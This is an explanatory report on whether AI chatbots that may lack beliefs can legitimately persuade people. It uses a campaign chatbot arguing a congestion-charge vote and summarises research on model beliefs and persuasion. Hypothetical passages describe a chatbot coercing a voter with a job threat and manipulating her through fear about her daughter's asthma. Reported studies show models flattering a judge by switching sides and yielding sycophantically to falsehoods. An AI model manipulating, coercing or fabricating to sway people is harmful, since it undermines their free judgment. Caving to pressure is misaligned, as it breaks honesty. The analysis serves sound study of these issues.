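# Persuasion without belief: whether AI systems that believe nothing can legitimately change minds, and how far to trust their arguments

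## Persuasion, belief and argument: the terms of the question

Persuasion by artificial intelligence is the use of AI systems, mostly chatbots built on large language models, to change what people think through conversation. Theories of persuasion date back to Plato, and nearly all of them assume a human speaker who has opinions and may or may not be sincere. Chatbots fit this description poorly. A chatbot can argue well for a policy and change some readers' minds, but philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether it believes anything, and it will usually argue for whichever side it is instructed to support.

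Suppose a city is about to vote on a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre at busy hours. A campaign in favour of the charge sets up a chatbot and instructs it to argue for the charge. The campaign is the chatbot's *deployer*, the person or organisation that sets a system to work and chooses its instructions. A resident who drives to work and plans to vote no gets a text message, with a notice that an AI system writes the replies and that the campaign pays for it. She answers anyway. They discuss fairness, buses and the length of her commute for fifteen minutes, and by the end she plans to vote yes. The same chatbot would have argued against the charge just as fluently if opponents had set it up and instructed it to do so.

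Real campaigns already work this way, with the client choosing which side the AI argues for. Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, described platforms whose bots imitate political candidates and hold personalised conversations with thousands of potential voters at once. Clients of one vendor, Convos, supply candidate biographies, platforms and policies, which the company uses to train an agent that texts voters. Convos encourages campaigns to disclose the AI in the opening text, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. Deseret News (2026) listed the training material as a candidate's website, past remarks and favourite talking points. In a Wisconsin Supreme Court race, a political action committee aligned with the Democrats hired Convos to message more than a million voters. KSL's *Political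 campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reported that this led to over 10,000 conversations in less than three weeks.

The resident's change of mind is plausible. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and human persuaders argue for fixed positions on ten British policy issues. Among participants who began by opposing the position, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, against 24–34% for the various groups of human persuaders, which included elite debaters. Most of the effect had gone when the researchers asked again five to ten months later, but a short-lived effect may be enough for a campaign whose vote is next week.

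### How a language model comes to argue a side

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In the first and longest stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the parameters so as to raise

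$$\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token that actually came next at position $t$. Truth does not appear in this formula. It matters indirectly, since a model that has picked up the facts will often predict better what people wrote about them. But people also wrote newspaper columns, council minutes and consultants' reports on both sides of every quarrel over road pricing, and a model that predicts all of these well has to pick up how each side's case usually runs. To write something new, the system draws a token from the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

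At this stage the model might just as easily continue the resident's angry message as reply to it. Developers train it further to reply, which is called *post-training*. They typically show it examples of good answers, then collect ratings of its own answers and adjust its parameters towards the kind that raters prefer. Post-training can make a model more polite, cautious or persuasive. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds* reports that some chatbots post-trained to persuade were up to 51% more convincing than chatbots without that training.

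The model is given its side last, in text instructions that the deployer writes before the conversation starts. The resident never sees these instructions, which may include a page of facts about the scheme. The probability of each token depends on everything before it, so a line such as "argue for the charge" affects every sentence of the replies. If the deployer replaces "for" with "against", the model argues the opposite case with its parameters unchanged.

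Researchers have tried that swap on real voters. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, assigned chatbots to argue for one candidate or the other before the 2024 American presidential election. People who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot were about three percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than people who talked with the pro-Trump one, and about two points less likely to say they would vote for Trump. These are modest effects on stated intentions. The team found larger effects in Canada and Poland, again in both directions. Their experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic substances is closer to the congestion charge, since it concerned a policy rather than a candidate. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated*,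 reported that the chatbot in that experiment also moved people whether it argued for the measure or against it.

### What happened to the resident

The chatbot did not spend the whole quarter of an hour persuading her. Early on she asks which hours the charge would cover, and it replies that the charge would apply on weekdays from seven to ten and from four to seven. Here the chatbot is *informing* her. It gives her the fact she asked for, and an honest chatbot working for the other campaign would have given the same reply.

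Persuasion starts when she complains that people like her have no choice but to drive, and the chatbot answers with a case meant to bring her round. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, adopts a definition from the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe, for whom persuasion is "a successful intentional effort at influencing another's mental state through communication" where the other person has some measure of freedom. The conditions are easy to try on the example:

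- Success: if she had shrugged and kept her view, the chatbot would only have attempted to persuade her.
- Direction: if the messages had irritated her into firmer opposition, they would have changed her attitude without persuading her of anything.
- Freedom: she could have stopped replying at any point, and she could have read the whole case and still voted no.
- Intention: the campaign plainly has one. Whether the chatbot has any, and whether the campaign's is enough, is much less clear.

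*Rational persuasion* is narrower. It means changing someone's attitude only by giving reasons that the person recognises and acts on.

If the chatbot instead writes that the campaign will send her employer a list of everyone who refuses to sign its petition, it is using *coercion*. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) explains coercion in terms of "irresistible incentives" such as a threat of bodily harm. A threat to her job is milder but works the same way. It may well get her signature, but it gives her no reason to think the charge is a good idea, and she may like the charge less than before.

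Or suppose she has mentioned that her daughter has asthma. The chatbot stops discussing traffic and sends message after message about children in ambulances, although the family lives miles from any road that the charge would affect. It works on her fear without threatening her or giving her a reason that bears on her daughter. This is *manipulation*, influence that is neither force nor rational persuasion and that most people think wrong. Philosophers dispute its exact definition and whether it is a kind of persuasion. McKenna contrasts manipulation with persuasion, while El-Sayed and colleagues treat it as one form of persuasion, with rational persuasion as the other. On both accounts, the ambulance messages differ from a reason that she can weigh.

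Real cases are rarely so crude. McKenna points out that a speaker can manipulate an audience by presenting a highly selective set of facts, even in a neutral tone and while claiming to add no spin. A chatbot told to argue for the charge has been told to select facts that favour it. The example is therefore more troublesome when the chatbot is polite and every sentence she reads is true and relevant.

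In the polite version, the chatbot at one point writes, more or less, that the road into the centre is full at eight in the morning; that each extra car delays the cars behind it, and its driver pays nothing for that delay; that a charge would make the driver pay something, so people who can easily travel later or take the bus will do so; and that the road will then move faster for everyone still on it, including the resident. This is an *argument*, a set of premises offered in support of a conclusion, and the resident can assess it step by step. At the third step, she might ask whether enough people really can travel later, and the answer doesn't depend on who wrote the argument.

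A minute later the chatbot adds that traffic fell by a fifth when a city of similar size brought in a charge. She can't work this out for herself, so the sentence is *testimony*, a statement offered as true, which she accepts on the source's word if she accepts it at all. If she looked the figure up, she would be relying on somebody else's word. The two kinds of support mix, because the figure quickly becomes a premise: it worked there, this city is similar, so it will probably work here. The AI systems that Hackenburg and colleagues tested made about 37 checkable factual claims in an average conversation, so a resident in their experiment would have had many claims to accept or reject.

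### Having no beliefs, and arguing regardless of them

A friend who hears about all this may object that the chatbot "doesn't mean any of it". The objection runs together two different claims:

- The chatbot is a *persuader without beliefs*: it changes minds by argument while having no beliefs at all, about the charge or about anything else.
- The chatbot is an *indifferent persuader*: it may have beliefs, but it argues for its assigned side whatever they are.

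In this report, a belief is a state of taking something to be true that guides what its holder says, infers and does. Theories differ on what else a belief requires, so whether language models have beliefs depends partly on the theory.

A barrister shows that the claims are separate. She takes the client who comes to her, and would have argued the other side if the other party had come first. She may privately think her client is in the wrong. She is therefore an indifferent persuader in her choice of side. But she still has beliefs that guide how she builds the case, such as that a certain witness is weak or that the judge dislikes long speeches. She also has beliefs about what is true, which is why a rule against knowingly misleading the court can bind her.

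Something can also lack beliefs without being available to both sides. A recorded telephone message in favour of the charge has no beliefs, though the person who recorded it presumably does. It plays the same case every time, so nobody can instruct it to argue against the charge. A language model might lack beliefs and be available to both sides, or it might be available to both sides and still have beliefs.

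The claims also have different implications for whether a persuader can lie. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) takes a widely accepted definition from the philosopher Arnold Isenberg, in which a lie is "a statement made by one who does not believe it" with the intention of getting someone else to believe it. Every statement from a persuader without beliefs would meet the first half of that definition, even when it gave the correct hours of the charge. On a stricter definition, under which a liar must believe the statement to be *false*, such a persuader could never lie. Neither result is much use to the resident. If an indifferent persuader does have beliefs, it makes sense to ask the ordinary question of whether it told her something it took to be false.

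The best direct evidence on how the two claims relate in current systems is an experiment with AI debate, a proposed method of supervising AI in which two systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. To find stable opinions in four language models, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, asked each model 300 questions without agreed answers, most of them moral dilemmas. They asked each question five times and took the most common answer as the model's stance. Then they reworded the questions and discarded every one that any model answered inconsistently, which left 145. On those, the models argued both for and against their own stances without needing special training in dishonesty.

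When the models could choose a side and had no information about the judge, they rarely departed from their stances. When the researchers described a judge with contrary leanings, the models often switched to the judge's side. The judge, itself a language model, more often sided with arguments that matched the debater's stance, although a different model rated the arguments *against* the stance as clearer and more relevant. But the judge tended to pick the same answer to a given question whoever argued for it, so the debaters may have done better on their own side only because the judge already leaned that way. Carro and colleagues also call their way of measuring belief relatively weak.

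Someone who thinks language models have beliefs can cite these stable stances as evidence, and a sceptic can reply that they are only regularities in output. Both have to accept that the models argued against those stances on request. A system that is indifferent in this sense will argue either side, but it may still argue one somewhat better than the other.

A developer can also change which positions a model will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies behind the most capable systems could use this control to tilt political contests. If a company trained its model to refuse every request to argue against congestion charges, the model would no longer be available to both sides of the city's vote. The refusals would not settle whether the model believed anything about congestion charges.

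So pointing out that the chatbot had no convictions, or that it would have argued the other side, does not settle the resident's case. People can use fair or unfair means to lead someone to a conclusion, whether or not it is true, and she can be right to distrust a source even when its argument is sound. Three questions need separate answers. Did the chatbot, or the campaign through it, persuade her, or did her mind change in some way that only resembles persuasion? In either case, was this a legitimate way to change a voter's mind? And given what she could check and what she knew about where the messages came from, should she have changed her mind?

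## Whether language models have beliefs

Suppose the campaign's chatbot tells the resident that traffic will fall if the city brings in the charge. If the chatbot believes this, the belief should also affect what it infers about bus times and which side of a bet on next year's traffic it would take. Philosophers mostly agree that a belief should have such wider effects, but they disagree about whether these are enough for belief, or whether a believer also needs a certain kind of internal structure or conscious experience.

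### What a believer needs

*Dispositionalism* is the view that to believe something is to tend, across a wide range of situations, to act as if it were true. In the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, a woman believes that the bus leaves at eight if she tends to act in ways that would get her what she wants were the bus to leave at eight and her other beliefs true. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) call the view *narrow* when it doesn't mention conscious experience, and they conclude that some existing AI systems have beliefs according to narrow dispositionalism.

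Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example is the *language agent*, a program that wraps a language model in software for keeping records and making plans. In a simulated town called Smallville, each agent had a file of sentences about its observations and goals. The software passed the important sentences to the language model, which wrote a plan for the next day. One agent, whose file included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited other residents and asked what they would like to do there. They consider a sentence in the file the best candidate for a belief, because it shapes what the agent later says and does.

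The resident's chatbot need not have such a file, and a language model by itself, as they note, cannot form memories or carry out long-term plans. The chatbot's closest equivalent is the campaign's page of facts. If that page says that traffic fell by a fifth in a similar city, the chatbot will probably repeat the figure in many replies. Before calling this a belief, a dispositionalist would want to know whether the chatbot also relies on the figure when nobody wants it to argue, such as when it forecasts revenue from the charge.

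*Wide* dispositionalism also requires conscious experience. Eric Schwitzgebel, its best-known recent defender, holds that believing traffic will fall includes being prone to certain experiences, such as feeling surprised if the road is as full as ever. On his view, a chatbot that behaved the right way but had no experiences would be a borderline case of a believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that experience belongs in the theory. They argue that if aliens contacted us, we could know they had beliefs while remaining unsure whether they were conscious.

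Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett defended *interpretationism*. As Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define it, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald point out that very simple creatures could qualify, and that the view does not presuppose consciousness. Dennett excludes thermometers by requiring that attributing beliefs to a thing explain it better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact does, and we can predict a thermometer's reading without attributing beliefs to it. Attributing beliefs to a chatbot is much more useful, since no human observer could work through its billions of parameters by hand.

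Schwitzgebel has estimated that most philosophers of mind hold some form of *representationalism*. On this view, a system that believes traffic will fall must have an internal state that means traffic will fall and that helps cause the system's behaviour. Behaviour alone can't show whether such a state exists, so researchers have to look inside the system. In a language model, the candidates are its *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it processes text.

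Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, discuss an experiment in which researchers trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the rules or the board. The researchers then trained a separate program, called a *probe*, to guess from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time, so the activations carried information about the board. Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence in this and other studies that language models represent the world. But they think that beliefs also require stable dispositions to act, and they call the data on those dispositions inconclusive.

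A probe can find information that the model itself never uses. The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein therefore ask more of a representation before they call it a belief. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists the conditions:

- *Accuracy*: the representations should be true where we would expect the system to have true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: they should fit together, so that a belief and the matching disbelief do not occur side by side.
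- *Uniformity*: the same kind of representation should occur across many subjects.
- *Use*: the system should typically draw on them in producing its output.

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the last condition. The researchers gave two models, Llama-3 70B and Gemma-3 27B, questions that the models normally answered correctly, along with a false suggestion, such as that the capital of France is New York according to the BBC. While the model reasoned towards an answer, they measured how often they could read "Paris" or "New York" out of its activations. Whichever dominated predicted the final answer. When they artificially strengthened one of the two, they steered the answer in 66.7–85.4% of cases.

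This is good evidence that the activations help to cause the answer. It is weaker evidence of belief, because a model can represent New York without taking it to be the capital. A name may be active because the model is about to reject it. The team averaged over the whole stretch of reasoning to reduce that problem, but the average still represents only a city, not a claim about it.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever do not rely on such conditions. Goldstein and Levinstein describe them as arguing directly from the fact that chatbots answer questions and make suggestions to the conclusion that chatbots have beliefs and desires. The starting point is natural enough. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, remarks that if people wrote such replies, we would assume that they wanted to give a cooperative answer and believed that their words gave one.

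The campaign's chatbot is awkward for this argument, because its answer to whether the charge is fair changes with the client. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has proposed a description that fits it better, in which a chatbot plays a role. On this description, "I believe the charge is fair" is a line spoken in character, and the underlying model has no opinion of its own. Shanahan illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of one object and keeps it in mind throughout. A chatbot says it has thought of an object, answers questions about it, and names one when the player gives up. But if the player has it generate that last reply again, it may name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well.

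### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

According to interpretationism, whether a system has beliefs depends on how well attributing beliefs to it predicts its behaviour, which researchers can measure. Smolin and Wilder (2026) did this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* by asking models about the same unknown in many different ways. They start from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's definition, under which a system has particular beliefs and desires when assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.

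They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains:

- *Medicine*: the model read a patient's profile, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease.
- *A game*: the model read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown was whether a particular player was one.
- *Social science*: the model read the materials of a survey experiment, and the unknown was which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

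Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the unknown was, once as a number, once on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely" and once as a choice among ranges. Another asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining twelve asked for a decision under a stated rule, at four levels and in three wordings. At one level, the first wording told the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least 20%. The second told it that missing a sick patient was four times as costly as screening a healthy one. The third offered a bet that gained four points if the patient was sick and lost one point otherwise. For anyone who simply wants the best average result, these are the same problem. If the probability is $z$, the bet is worth taking when

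$$4z - (1 - z) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when } z > \tfrac{1}{5}.$$

Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single hidden number $z$, between 0 and 1, lies behind all sixteen answers to a case. They interpret it as the model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no decision they assumed that

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a=1 \mid z) = \alpha + \beta \cdot \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

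where $a=1$ means yes. The number $\alpha$ reflects how readily the model says yes to that prompt, and $\beta$, which has to be positive, reflects how sharply its decision depends on $z$. The probability that the model states in words scatters around $z$ itself, which fixes the scale.

With the made-up values $\alpha = 2.77$ and $\beta = 2$, a model is equally likely to answer yes or no when $z$ is 0.2. It answers yes about 16% of the time when $z$ is 0.1, and about 94% of the time when $z$ is 0.5. With $\beta = 10$, and $\alpha$ adjusted so that yes and no are still equally likely at 0.2, it would almost never answer yes at 0.1 and almost always at 0.5. Stronger real models came closer to this second pattern.

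The equation is deliberately rigid, so a higher $z$ can only make yes more likely. A flexible enough formula could fit any behaviour with one number, and a good fit would then mean nothing. Smolin and Wilder fitted the equation on some cases and then moved to new ones, where they inferred $z$ from one group of answers and used it to predict the others. For example, they predicted the thirteen decisions from the three statements of probability.

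For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60–90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Those models' decisions rose only loosely with $z$ and were affected by the wording of the problem, so they often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in other words. This effect had largely gone in the strongest models, whose behaviour also remained predictable when Smolin and Wilder left a whole wording or domain out of the fitting. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions.

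Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that the models believe anything. A hospital's risk calculator, which turns a patient's details into a probability and compares it with a threshold, would fit the equation perfectly, yet few people think it believes that the patient is ill. Unlike the calculator, a language model does this for subjects as different as werewolves and survey experiments, and it takes the threshold from a description in ordinary English. An interpretationist will regard that range as a large part of what having beliefs is, but a representationalist will still ask what inside the model corresponds to $z$.

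The experiment also did not test models that had been told to argue for a side, as the campaign's chatbot has. Every prompt asked for a judgment or a decision. Because the chatbot's instructions tell it to argue, its messages to the resident are a poor measure of its $z$. One could instead interrupt the conversation and offer the chatbot a bet on next year's traffic. If it bet as it would have without the campaign's instructions, that would suggest it has a degree of belief that the instructions don't change.

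### Giving way to pressure

Nobody tried to persuade Smolin and Wilder's models, but models often change their answers when someone does. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) describes a test in which nine models answered multiple-choice questions and then faced three rounds of persuasion towards either the right answer or a wrong one. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, initially answered 55.85% of questions correctly on a test of knowledge and reasoning. Its accuracy fell to 27.32% after misleading persuasion and rose to 93.52% after persuasion towards the right answer.

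GPT-4o abandoned about 51% of its correct answers and about 85% of its incorrect ones when someone argued against them. A system that agreed with whoever spoke last would have abandoned both at the same rate. GPT-4o may have recognised better reasons, or it may have been less confident in its wrong answers from the start. In either case, its initial answers had some effect on what it said later.

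*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) applies a similar method to six models and measures their stated beliefs after each turn, because comparing only the first and last answers does not show when a model begins to yield. The term "stated beliefs" is apt because these experiments record changes in what a model writes. It is harder to find out whether anything else changes with it.

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, looked for commitments that models would not give up. They define a *core belief* as one on which so much else depends that its holder protects it even when she cannot answer an argument against it. For example, someone who loses an argument with a clever flat-earther usually still thinks that the Earth is round. The team pressed models to accept five falsehoods: that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that Barcelona is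 the capital of Spain, that evolution is false and that 2 + 2 = 5.

The researchers pressed the models without offering any evidence about the Earth, the Moon or Spain. They appealed to friendship and trust, or told the model that it was only repeating its training data and so knew nothing. They used small concessions to press for larger ones, and they described the model's debating habits to it. All eight models in the first round, in October 2025, gave way, typically after three to eight turns. In February 2026 the team tried eight successors, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Some resisted the appeals to friendship that had worked on the older models, but they too gave way after sceptical arguments about whether a language model can know anything.

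These results are easy to overstate. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as yielding if it suspended judgment, even if it never endorsed the falsehood. They ran each conversation five times and counted the model as yielding if it did so even once, so they can show that models yield but not how often. They also give two incompatible accounts of whether a conversation stopped once the model had yielded, which makes the number of turns hard to interpret. They did not test people with the same script.

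Yielding alone does not show that a model had no belief to begin with. The resident gave up her opposition to the charge within fifteen minutes, and we wouldn't conclude that she had never had a view. A state that no argument could shift would be a strange sort of belief. Sokol and colleagues say that their argument doesn't require settling whether models have beliefs, and they conclude only that these five commitments did not behave like core ones.

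When a model changes its answer, what prompted the change matters more than the change itself. If a man agreed that the Earth was flat because a friend had asked him to trust her, we would think that he had never firmly believed it was round, or that he was humouring her. Similarly, a model might have held the belief only weakly, or might still hold it and be going along with the user. Someone who thinks that models have no beliefs will offer a third explanation, that the model was only continuing the conversation in the direction it had taken.

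Choosing between these explanations requires looking at other behaviour. After GPT-4o wrote that the Earth was flat, it described ships receding into haze and a sun circling overhead like a lamp. A change of belief would spread to connected claims in this way, but so would a novelist's premise. A better test would be to ask the model, in the same conversation, to plan a flight from Santiago to Sydney. If the route assumed a globe, the model would have changed its words but kept its belief. Sokol and colleagues suggest looking inside the model to see whether its representation of the claim changes when it starts to agree.

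There is also no agreement on why the newer models resist pressure more. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described work to reduce *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to agree with its user, but Sokol and colleagues cannot tell whether this work caused the improvement. They think a commitment could count even if training produced it. They would call the resistance a superficial constraint if it covered only the kinds of pressure the model was trained to resist. But if the model also resists new kinds of pressure, on claims it was not prepared for, its commitment behaves like a lasting one.

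### Whose belief it would be

When a model writes at the eighth turn that the Earth is flat, its parameters are the same as they were at the first. Anyone who opens a new conversation will again meet a model that says the Earth is round. So it is unclear what, if anything, has changed its mind. Philosophers have proposed three candidates for the believer:

- the *model*, meaning the parameters that every conversation shares;
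- the *instance*, meaning those parameters together with the text of one conversation;
- the *persona*, meaning a character that the model plays, perhaps in many conversations.

Ordinary users probably have something like the persona in mind. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) describes a "quasi-persistent identity" that people talk to when they talk to ChatGPT or Claude.

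Smolin and Wilder ran an experiment that bears on the choice between model and instance. They had two models each reason about the same case five separate times, and asked for a probability five times after each stretch of reasoning. With 30 cases, this gave 750 answers per model in each domain. About half the variation between answers to the same case depended on which stretch of reasoning came before. In a larger version with all sixteen prompts, answers that followed one stretch of reasoning still predicted answers that followed another, though usually less well than they predicted other answers from the same stretch.

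A model's opinion about a case therefore seems to depend on both its parameters, which supply a rough starting view, and the reasoning in a particular conversation, which shifts it. This qualifies the lesson of the twenty questions game. The chatbot in that game had settled on nothing, whereas in Smolin and Wilder's experiment the reasoning the model had already written partly settled what it would say next.

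The choice matters considerably in the city example. Suppose both campaigns use the same model. If beliefs belong to the parameters, the two chatbots share one set of beliefs. If that set includes a view about the charge, one of the chatbots is arguing against its own view, which puts it in the barrister's position. If beliefs belong to the instance, the chatbot that texts the resident formed its beliefs during their conversation, partly from the campaign's instructions and partly from what she wrote, and other voters' chatbots may not share them.

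If beliefs belong to the persona, the supporter of the charge and the opponent could both be sincere, and each campaign would have had a believer made to its specification. Convos, whose bots imitate particular candidates, would then be producing believers too. This idea is less far-fetched than it sounds, but a persona would have to do more than talk to count as a believer. For example, it would have to bet on next year's traffic as a real supporter of the charge would. Carro and colleagues found that AI debaters were more persuasive when they argued in line with their measured views, which is slight evidence that a model's own leanings persist when it is assigned a role.

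### How much of the premise survives

The premise that a chatbot has no beliefs at all is hardest to defend on an interpretationist view. In the strongest models, a degree of belief about a single question predicts a wide range of decisions, provided nobody has pressed the model on that question. Smolin and Wilder waver about weaker models. They suggest in one place that even these have degrees of belief, though perhaps not in the form of probabilities, and say in another that early models may not be worth describing this way.

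Narrow dispositionalists can use the same evidence, but they should give more weight to the experiments on pressure. If a model stops treating the Earth as round after a few appeals to friendship, it has only part of the tendency that a typical human believer has. For narrow dispositionalists, the sensible view may be that models have firm beliefs about some things and hardly any about others. If so, it would be too simple to say that language models in general have beliefs or lack them.

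Among representationalists, the premise that AI systems believe nothing is still open. The evidence that models represent the world is strong, and Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues have shown that some of those representations help to cause answers. But nobody has yet shown that a model takes a coherent set of these representations, across subjects, to be true. Such evidence would count against the premise even if the model felt nothing.

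Of these theories, wide dispositionalism best supports the premise that AI systems believe nothing, but even it does not support the premise fully. If models have no experiences, they fall short of full belief under this theory, but on Schwitzgebel's version they would still be borderline believers if they behaved in the right ways. On Shanahan's account, the underlying model has no beliefs, and the persona has them only in the sense that Hamlet does.

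The resident can't settle these questions from the messages on her phone. Whichever theory is right, she can learn very little about what the chatbot believes from the message that traffic will fall, because the campaign decided in advance which side the chatbot would argue.

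## Whether persuading someone requires a mind

The resident may not need to know what the chatbot believes to say whether it persuaded her. Philosophers who define persuasion rarely mention the persuader's beliefs, but they usually mention the persuader's intentions, which a system without a mind doesn't have.

Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, define rational persuasion in four clauses. One party, A, rationally persuades another, B, to adopt an attitude if:

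1. A brings it about that B adopts the attitude;
2. A does so only by giving B reasons for it;
3. B adopts it because she recognises at least some of those reasons;
4. A intends all of this.

They claim only that meeting all four clauses is enough for rational persuasion. They find it plausible that each clause is also necessary, but don't rely on that. So if the chatbot fails a clause, its conversation with the resident isn't a clear case of rational persuasion, though someone could still argue that it is a less obvious one.

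### The chatbot against the definition

The chatbot meets the first clause if its messages caused the resident to change her mind. One conversation can't establish this, because she might have changed it anyway. But the experiments on voters show that such conversations change some people's minds.

The clause on reasons is stricter. For Mitchell and Douglas, a reason is a fact that really counts in favour of an attitude, and A has to state it explicitly. This rules out hypnosis, and also subliminal images of damaged lungs in a video about smoking, even though smoking does damage lungs. Threats and bribes fail because they work by adding a penalty or a reward. The chatbot's argument about road space passes if its premises are true, because the chatbot explicitly states that each extra car delays the cars behind it, and that fact counts in favour of the charge.

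If the chatbot made up the claim that traffic fell by a fifth in a similar city, the claim gave the resident no reason, however convincing she found it. A may use *only* reasons, so one invented figure that helped to change her mind would be enough to fail the clause. This could easily happen in a conversation with dozens of factual claims. But the problem doesn't depend on whether the persuader has a mind, because a human canvasser who misremembered the figure would fail in the same way.

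The third clause is about B's mind. Mitchell and Douglas imagine someone who calls a friend to urge her to replace her old phone because it is insecure. The friend doesn't care about security, but she notices during the call how poor the sound is and decides to buy a new phone. The caller's reasons played no part in her decision, so the caller did not rationally persuade her. Similarly, the chatbot would not have rationally persuaded the resident if she had read its messages while stuck in a queue of cars and the queue had changed her mind.

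That leaves intention. The campaign has one, but it didn't write the messages, and the chatbot that wrote them may have none.

None of the four clauses requires A to believe the conclusion. The barrister who doubts her client can meet them all, since she intends the judge to find for the client because of the reasons she gives. An indifferent persuader can therefore engage in rational persuasion.

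A persuader without any beliefs has more difficulty meeting the clause on intention, because that clause also covers the premises. Suppose a human canvasser invents the figure of a fifth and it happens to be correct. He has stated a fact that counts in favour of the charge, but he didn't intend to give a reason, because he thought he was making it up. To intend to give someone a reason, a speaker presumably has to believe that what he says is true and relevant. The barrister can meet this condition without believing her conclusion, but something with no beliefs can't, and it is hard to see how it could intend anything else either.

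### Why accidents do not count

Mitchell and Douglas include intention in their account of persuasion to distinguish persuading someone from merely having that effect. Suppose two traffic engineers are discussing road pricing on a bus, and a resident overhears them and changes her mind. They caused the change by stating good reasons, and she recognised those reasons. But they did not know she was listening, so it would be strange to say that they persuaded her.

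McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, describes a case of influence that involves no argument. A man defers so completely to a political commentator that he adopts the commentator's opinion on taxes as soon as he learns it. The commentator has great influence over him but has not persuaded him of anything. It would be more natural to call this persuasion if the man had changed his mind after reading something the commentator had written.

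The intention doesn't have to be present when the listener changes her mind. Suppose the resident borrows a book arguing for road pricing, whose author died in 1990. Neither the book nor the author has any intentions now, but the author did intend to convince readers with the reasons he gave. Although he didn't know the resident would be one of them, Mitchell and Douglas hold that someone who sets out to persuade a group also intends to persuade each person in it. On their definition, then, the author can rationally persuade the resident even though he is dead.

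A proof printed by a computer is a harder case. Suppose a mathematician doubts a conjecture and leaves a program running overnight to search for a proof or a counterexample. In the morning she finds a proof, checks every line and changes her mind. The program changed her mind by printing valid steps, and she accepted the conclusion because she followed them. But nobody intended her to believe the conjecture. The program had no intentions about her opinion, its programmer wanted it to find proofs and may never have heard of this conjecture, and the mathematician only wanted to know the answer.

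The mathematician seems to have as good a reason to believe the conjecture as she would if a colleague had written the same proof to convince her. The program's lack of intention affects only what we can say about the source. We can ask whether a colleague was being honest and whether he should have tried to convince her at all, but we can't ask this about the program, except perhaps about whoever built it or chose to run it.

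So a person can change her mind rationally without anyone having persuaded her. This means the resident can't judge whether her change of mind was rational by finding out whether the chatbot had intentions. She would need to know whether it had intentions to decide whether to hold the chatbot, the campaign or nobody responsible.

McKenna considers three ways to make sense of AI persuasion if it is doubtful that AI systems have intentions:

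- *Drop the requirement*: redefine persuasion so that it need not be intentional.
- *Grant the intentions*: argue that AI systems have mental states, and intentions in particular.
- *Move the intentions*: call AI a "persuasive technology", as the philosopher Luciano Floridi does, and say that the people who use it do the persuading.

McKenna considers the first two unpromising and adopts the third without arguing against the others at length. They deserve a closer look.

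### Whether "persuade" names only an effect

People already use the word "persuade" without requiring the persuader to have a mind. They say that the evidence persuaded the jury, for example, without meaning that the evidence intended to.

The philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between *illocutionary* and *perlocutionary* acts, from *How To Do Things with Words*, helps to explain this usage. An illocutionary act is something a speaker does *in* speaking, such as warning, promising or arguing. A perlocutionary act is something she does *by* speaking, such as alarming, amusing or persuading her listener. As a rough test, an act is illocutionary if a speaker can perform it by announcing it. Saying "I warn you that the road is closed" gives a warning, but saying "I convince you that the road is closed" is not enough to convince anyone, because convincing depends on the effect on the listener.

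Persuading is a standard example of an act performed *by* speaking, and such acts can be unintentional. A doctor can alarm a patient with a remark meant to reassure. If "persuade" works like "alarm", the chatbot persuaded the resident when its messages changed her mind, whether or not it intended to.

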